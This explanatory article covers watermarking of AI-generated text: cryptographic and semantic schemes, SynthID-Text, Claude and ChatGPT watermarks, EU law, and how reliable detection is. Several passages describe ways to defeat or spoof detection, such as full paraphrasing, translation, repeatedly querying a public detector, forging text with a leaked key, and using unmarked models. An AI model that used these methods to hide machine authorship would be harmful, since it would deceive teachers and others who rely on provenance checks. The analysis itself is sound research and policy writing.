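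The strongest guarantees for weak watermarks come from cryptography. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir devised an undetectable watermark, meaning that without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even after seeing many of its answers. Aaronson's scheme doesn't meet this standard because it reuses the same pseudorandom numbers when a context repeats. He credits the three with substantially improving on his work.

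Undetectability concerns secrecy and quality, and does little to help a watermark survive editing. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, note that the undetectable watermark, like Aaronson's and the green list, needs unbroken runs of the original tokens. They describe a trade-off between secrecy and robustness in a simple scheme with two possible tokens and a context of ℓ tokens. Contexts start to repeat after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) answers, so secrecy requires a large ℓ. But the detector works only if errors affect much less than 1/ℓ of the tokens.

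Christ and Gunn's solution adapts error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some of its bits have changed. Redundancy normally creates visible patterns, but they constructed a pseudorandom code, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that certain well-studied problems, chiefly one called learning parity with noise, are hard to solve.

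To watermark an answer, the software generates a fresh codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and uses it in place of random bits. Suppose each token is a single bit and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.3. The software picks 1 with probability 0.6 if the codeword has a 1 at that position, and always picks 0 if the codeword has a 0. Since the codeword's bits look like fair coin flips, 1 still comes up 30% of the time. At a probability of 0.5, the token equals the codeword's bit. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, with less noise where the model's probabilities are closer to even.

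The detector's key is a list of secret parity checks. Each check picks out t positions at which a noise-free codeword has an even number of 1s. Unrelated text passes a check half the time. If each bit is wrong with probability q, a watermarked text passes with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2q)ᵗ/2.

With 20% of the bits wrong and t = 5, about 54% of the checks hold. The detector needs roughly 4,100 checks before the excess over 50% reaches five standard deviations. A code cannot have more independent checks than bits, so at one bit per token the text would have to be at least 4,100 tokens long. The 20% has to include noise from the model's own predictability as well as any editing. Smaller values of t make detection easier, but if t stays fixed as the codeword gets longer, an outsider can find the checks by trying all the combinations.

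With enough text and enough entropy, the watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below half the bits. If the text also has few repeated words, the watermark survives random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. Each substitution affects only one bit, whereas in Aaronson's scheme it can affect up to five n-grams. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) extends this approach to arbitrary edits, as long as the total number of substitutions, insertions and deletions stays below a fixed share of the text's length.

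These theorems don't guarantee that a watermark will survive paraphrasing, because their guarantees depend on how many tokens change, and a paraphraser can change nearly all of them. "The committee put off its decision until spring" and "Members won't vote before April" mean much the same thing but share no words. If the new tokens are unrelated to the codeword, their bits match it half the time by chance. The guarantee ends at exactly this 50% error rate, where no information remains for any code to recover. A light paraphrase that keeps much of the wording and order might stay within the limit, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

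Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but barely affects the watermark. Christ and Gunn warn that someone could make a harmless answer offensive by changing a few words, and the detector would still attribute it to the model. They therefore add a second detector, which checks a digital signature hidden in the text and identifies only passages the model wrote word for word.

### Watermarks in the meaning

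A watermark can survive a full paraphrase only if it depends on something the paraphrase preserves. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson asked whether a watermark could work at "the level of the underlying ideas" and how one would define that formally. By August 2026, he had become more hopeful because of recent methods that use a model's internal representations of concepts. He thought they seemed to work, though "with no theoretical guarantees".

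Selby identified the method Aaronson had linked to as Liu and Bu's and called it only "semi-semantic". It uses the meaning of the preceding text to decide which tokens to favour, but the signal still consists of individual tokens. Replacing a word in the preceding text with a synonym should therefore do little harm, but rewording the favoured tokens still removes evidence of the watermark.

His description also fits Adaptive, a watermark that Yepeng Liu and Yuheng Bu published in 2024, although Aaronson may have had later work in mind. Adaptive uses the meaning of the context and alters only tokens where the model has plenty of choice. SIR, the other semantic watermark in the tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, works like the green list but computes its lists from the meaning of the preceding tokens. Adaptive resisted the attacks best of the three. SIR did worse than the ordinary green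 list, so using the meaning of the context is evidently not enough by itself to make a watermark robust.

A fully semantic watermark would influence what the text says. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a story, in which the model could hide a signal in its choice of the characters' names and appearance. A paraphraser who keeps those details would keep the signal. But if the prompt specifies the details, the model can't hide a signal in them. An attacker who only needs a good story can also change the names, which is why the impossibility theorem, if its assumptions hold, applies to semantic watermarks too. They would offer the most protection where the writer has to keep the model's particular content.

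False positives are another difficulty for semantic watermarks. With Aaronson's scheme, the operator can calculate the false positive rate from the randomness of the key, without knowing anything about how people write. A semantic detector, however, could mistake the natural patterns in people's ideas for a watermark. Selby thought that an operator could control the rate by comparing a text's score under the real key with its scores under many random keys. He expected that a semantic watermark would either need more computing power to generate text or slightly distort the model's output.

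## Watermarks in use and the laws that require them

OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's scheme by November 2022 but never released it. In 2024, Google became the first large company to use a closely related scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when European law began to require watermarks.

### OpenAI's decision not to release

Aaronson says that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers might dislike the idea of a watermark and leave for a competitor that didn't use one. He describes this as a collective-action problem, in which each company might accept a watermark if its rivals had one too, but none wants to go first.

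The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's internal debate in August 2024. According to the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), the debate had lasted about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one. Two surveys from April 2023 help explain the hesitation. In the first, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes from the Journal's report, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. The second was a survey of ChatGPT users. BGR, a technology news site, reported that about a third of them would stop using the chatbot, but according to other accounts, nearly 30% would use it less if a rival had no watermark. Even the lower figure means risking a large share of customers for a tool that mainly benefits other people.

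OpenAI gave different reasons. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said its method was highly accurate, even against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but less robust against translation or "rewording with another generative model", which made it easy for bad actors to get around. By paraphrasing, OpenAI presumably meant changing a phrase here and there, since it listed full rewording by a model separately. The company also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language. It added that even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations at scale. At a rate of 0.1%, for example, a detector that checked ten million human-written texts would flag 10,000 of them.

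Both accounts may be true. When OpenAI began watermarking text in October 2026, rewriting still defeated the watermark, but the law now applied to its competitors as well. That fits Aaronson's explanation, though the law would have required OpenAI to watermark whether its doubts were technical or commercial.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company uses in Gemini, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software first draws candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. It might draw eight, for example, and pair them off. A pseudorandom function of the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate gives each one a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number in each pair advances, and a coin flip settles ties. Each round uses new numbers, and after three rounds one token is left. The tournament in Google DeepMind's paper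 has 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates, so the software instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities.

The detector recomputes the numbers for each token in a text and averages them. In unwatermarked text the average is about 0.5. Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. Half the time, the two candidates in a first-round match are different tokens, and the winner has a 1 unless both were given a 0, so it has a 1 with probability 3/4. Otherwise the candidates are the same token, and the probability is 1/2. The first-round average is therefore 0.625. If one token is certain, every match is between identical candidates and the average stays at 0.5, so this scheme depends on entropy just as Aaronson's does. It also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all keys, because every token is equally likely to be given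 a 1 before the key is chosen.

The published configuration uses four tokens of context, as Aaronson's prototype did, so edits and rewrites damage both watermarks in much the same way.

To test whether users noticed watermarking, Google served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of ordinary answers. There was no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The test covered about 20 million responses, so even a small drop in satisfaction should have been detectable. Ratings of single answers would not reveal a loss of variety between answers, and the test did not examine whether the watermark could be removed.

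Access to Google's detector for Gemini's text seems to be restricted. When Google announced its SynthID Detector portal in May 2025, it opened it to testers from a waiting list. Aaronson said late that year that people had to apply and that Google had been "stingy" in granting access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, nevertheless calls the detector public in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (2026). Google did release its text watermarking code for use with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (InfoQ, 2026). Developers can use that code to watermark and check the output of their own models, but they can't check Gemini's output without Google's key.

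### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that it is detectable as artificial. Providers must ensure their technical solutions are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

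The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) attributes the extra four months to the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation. Providers that fail to comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the lawyer Luiza Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

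A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet the requirement. According to Anthropic, it has around 190 signatories, including several of the major AI developers. OpenAI says the Code does not require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, which exempts many emails, product reviews and social media posts. Signatories also commit to giving certain organisations, but not necessarily the public, access to their detectors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but they tell their users that heavy paraphrasing or translation can make the watermark undetectable.

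The EU's robustness requirement does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the theorem rules out a watermark that no attacker can remove, while the Act requires robustness only as far as it is feasible. It is harder to say how much robustness a regulator can demand under that wording. If a better watermark becomes available, such as one tied to the text's meaning, a provider that keeps the older kind may find it harder to argue that it has done what is feasible.

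Aaronson had hoped California would solve the collective-action problem, but says the state then exempted text "for some reason". The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers only images, video and audio. It requires large providers to offer the public a free detection tool for those media, which is more than the European rules have so far produced for text.

### Claude and ChatGPT

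Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. It credited Aaronson's 2022 proposal as the origin of this family of methods. The watermark applies worldwide because the company did not yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region.

By early December, Anthropic had extended its watermark to older models too. The list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* runs from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 and covers both the company's own products and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the temperature or similar settings, because the watermark depends on entropy.

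Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that a rewrite that replaces every word will. It adds that one could then question whether the text is still AI-generated. That doubt is reasonable if a person rewrote the text, but much less so if another model did.

Translation can remove a watermark or add one. If other software translates Claude's text, the watermark may be lost, as in Aaronson's example of the French term paper. If Claude translates a text that a person wrote, the result carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word. When Claude only proofreads a text, it usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned companies that using Claude to tidy up or translate a press release could leave an AI signature on a document that people had drafted.

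OpenAI took a more limited approach. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, it described text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Its watermark, textGrain, applies by default only to ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can switch it on anywhere.

The method differs from Aaronson's only in that, at each step, the key selects one of several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, and the software then makes a fresh random draw from that version. The versions average out to the original probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, one version might change this to 80% and 20%, and another to 20% and 80%. The key's choice leaves a trace in the text, but the draw is still random, so repeating a prompt can produce different answers. OpenAI says it wanted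 more control over this trade-off between variety and detectability than SynthID or Meta's TextSeal offered.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%. At 200 tokens, the shortest length for which the Code requires a watermark, the detector therefore misses about a fifth of unedited passages even on a favourable subject. In 2024, the Journal described OpenAI's earlier tool as 99.9% effective, but that figure means little without the length of the text and the false positive rate.

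Detection also varies by language. OpenAI translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official EU languages and measured detection in all 24. The detection rate ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish, again with 1% false positives. For languages below 60%, OpenAI improved detection by strengthening the watermark.

Anthropic expects little watermarking in programming code because code often has to be exact, and OpenAI agrees that code offers fewer plausible choices than prose. But Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing and can usually solve a small problem in several equivalent ways. Both views could be right about different programs, since a ten-line function leaves much less room for such choices than a large project.

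### Who may use the detectors

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's detector for Claude's watermark was in private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups could apply for access, as could some businesses that need to check their own output. Anthropic says it plans to widen access. In August, Aaronson had understood that anyone would be able to check a text for the watermark.

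OpenAI's text detector is open to approved research and academic institutions that study where text comes from or how reliable detection is. That seems to exclude a school that only wants to check homework. Developers who switch on the watermark don't get the detector either. For images and audio, OpenAI offers a verification website that anyone can use. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quoted Aaronson as saying he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detection tools. His academic colleagues had been asking him for years how to tell whether students were using AI. For now he mostly refers them to Pangram, a commercial classifier that does not use watermarks.

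The companies face a dilemma, which came up in Aaronson's 2023 interview with Filan. If anyone can use the detector, a teacher can check an essay, but a student can also keep altering the essay until the detector no longer flags it. Sadasivan and colleagues found that access to the detector made their paraphrase attack more effective. If the companies keep the detector private, a student can still paraphrase but can't be sure that it worked. Teachers lose much more, because the watermark is useless to them without the detector.

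Publishing the key would be worse than opening the detector to the public. Anyone with the key could work out which tokens it favours and write a text that passes as the model's output, without the million queries that Sadasivan and colleagues needed for their spoofing experiment. A company can avoid this by keeping the key on its own servers and returning only the detection result, perhaps with a limit on queries. Digital signatures could also avoid it, since they use one key for signing and a different, public one for checking, but the signatures Christ and Gunn propose identify only passages that nobody has altered.

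OpenAI says it restricts its text detector because the detector may miss watermarks or give false positives. The concern is that honest users will read too much into a result, and wider access would make it worse even if nobody tried to evade detection.

### The dispute over a removable watermark

Mowshowitz thinks a watermark is worthwhile even though people can remove it, because most won't bother. He cites the AI-text detector Pangram as evidence. Anyone can keep revising a text until Pangram labels it "human", but in his observation almost nobody does, and people keep getting caught. He also argues that a student who removes the watermark from a model's essay has shown an intention to deceive, whereas one who simply hands the essay in might plead ignorance of the rules. If the student instead rewrites the whole essay in their own words, Mowshowitz counts that as a success.

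The comparison with Pangram is suggestive, but it rests on the people Mowshowitz has seen getting caught, and those who evaded detection are hard to count. The argument about intent also requires someone to discover that the watermark was removed. A paraphrased text scores like ordinary writing, so the watermark detector cannot show that it ever had a watermark. Mowshowitz expects other methods to help here, since a classifier such as Pangram may still recognise the style of a machine-made paraphrase.

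Danylo Yakymenko, a reader who commented on Aaronson's August 2026 post, objected that watermarks don't stop "any real criminals" because they are so easy to remove. He also feared that large American AI companies would use watermarking rules to entrench themselves. Few dispute the first point. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content from popular models can be identified, and predicts that watermarks will be of limited use where the stakes are high. A propaganda operation can use a paraphraser, or it can download an open-weight model and run it with sampling software that leaves out the watermark.

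The spread of watermarking makes casual removal a little harder. If someone asks Claude to reword an answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's watermark may disappear, but the new text carries Anthropic's. Someone with access to both detectors would still find evidence of AI. Removing watermarks this way is easy only with a capable model that doesn't add its own, such as ChatGPT outside the EU, where its text has no watermark by default.

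Mowshowitz worries most about people trusting the test too much. Someone who has removed the watermark, or used an unmarked model, can cite the negative result as proof of innocence. A university that acts only on watermark evidence would then be worse off than one with no detector.

### What a result means: a hypothetical class

The size of that problem depends on how many people paraphrase. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose teachers check 1,000 essays, 300 written by a watermarked model and 700 by students. The detector catches 99% of the unaltered AI essays, which is optimistic for short texts, and none of the paraphrased ones. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the human essays.

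| AI essays paraphrased | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | AI essays not flagged | AI share of unflagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 297 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 267.3 | 0.7 | 32.7 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 99 | 0.7 | 201 | 22% |

Before the check, each essay had a 30% chance of being the model's work. If only 30 students paraphrase, a negative result lowers that to 4.5%, which is useful though not conclusive. If 200 do, it falls only to 22%, and the teacher learns very little from the result. Essays from unmarked models have the same effect as paraphrased ones.

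A positive result is much more reliable. Even with 200 paraphrased essays, more than 99% of the flagged essays involved the model. That figure depends on the low false positive rate. At the 1% rate OpenAI uses in its published tests, the detector would flag seven human essays along with the 99 from the model, so about one accusation in fifteen would be false.

A correct positive also doesn't show who wrote the essay. If a student drafts it in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, the text they hand in will be watermarked even though the argument is entirely their own. The 0.7 in the table covers only chance matches with the key, so cases like this are additional.
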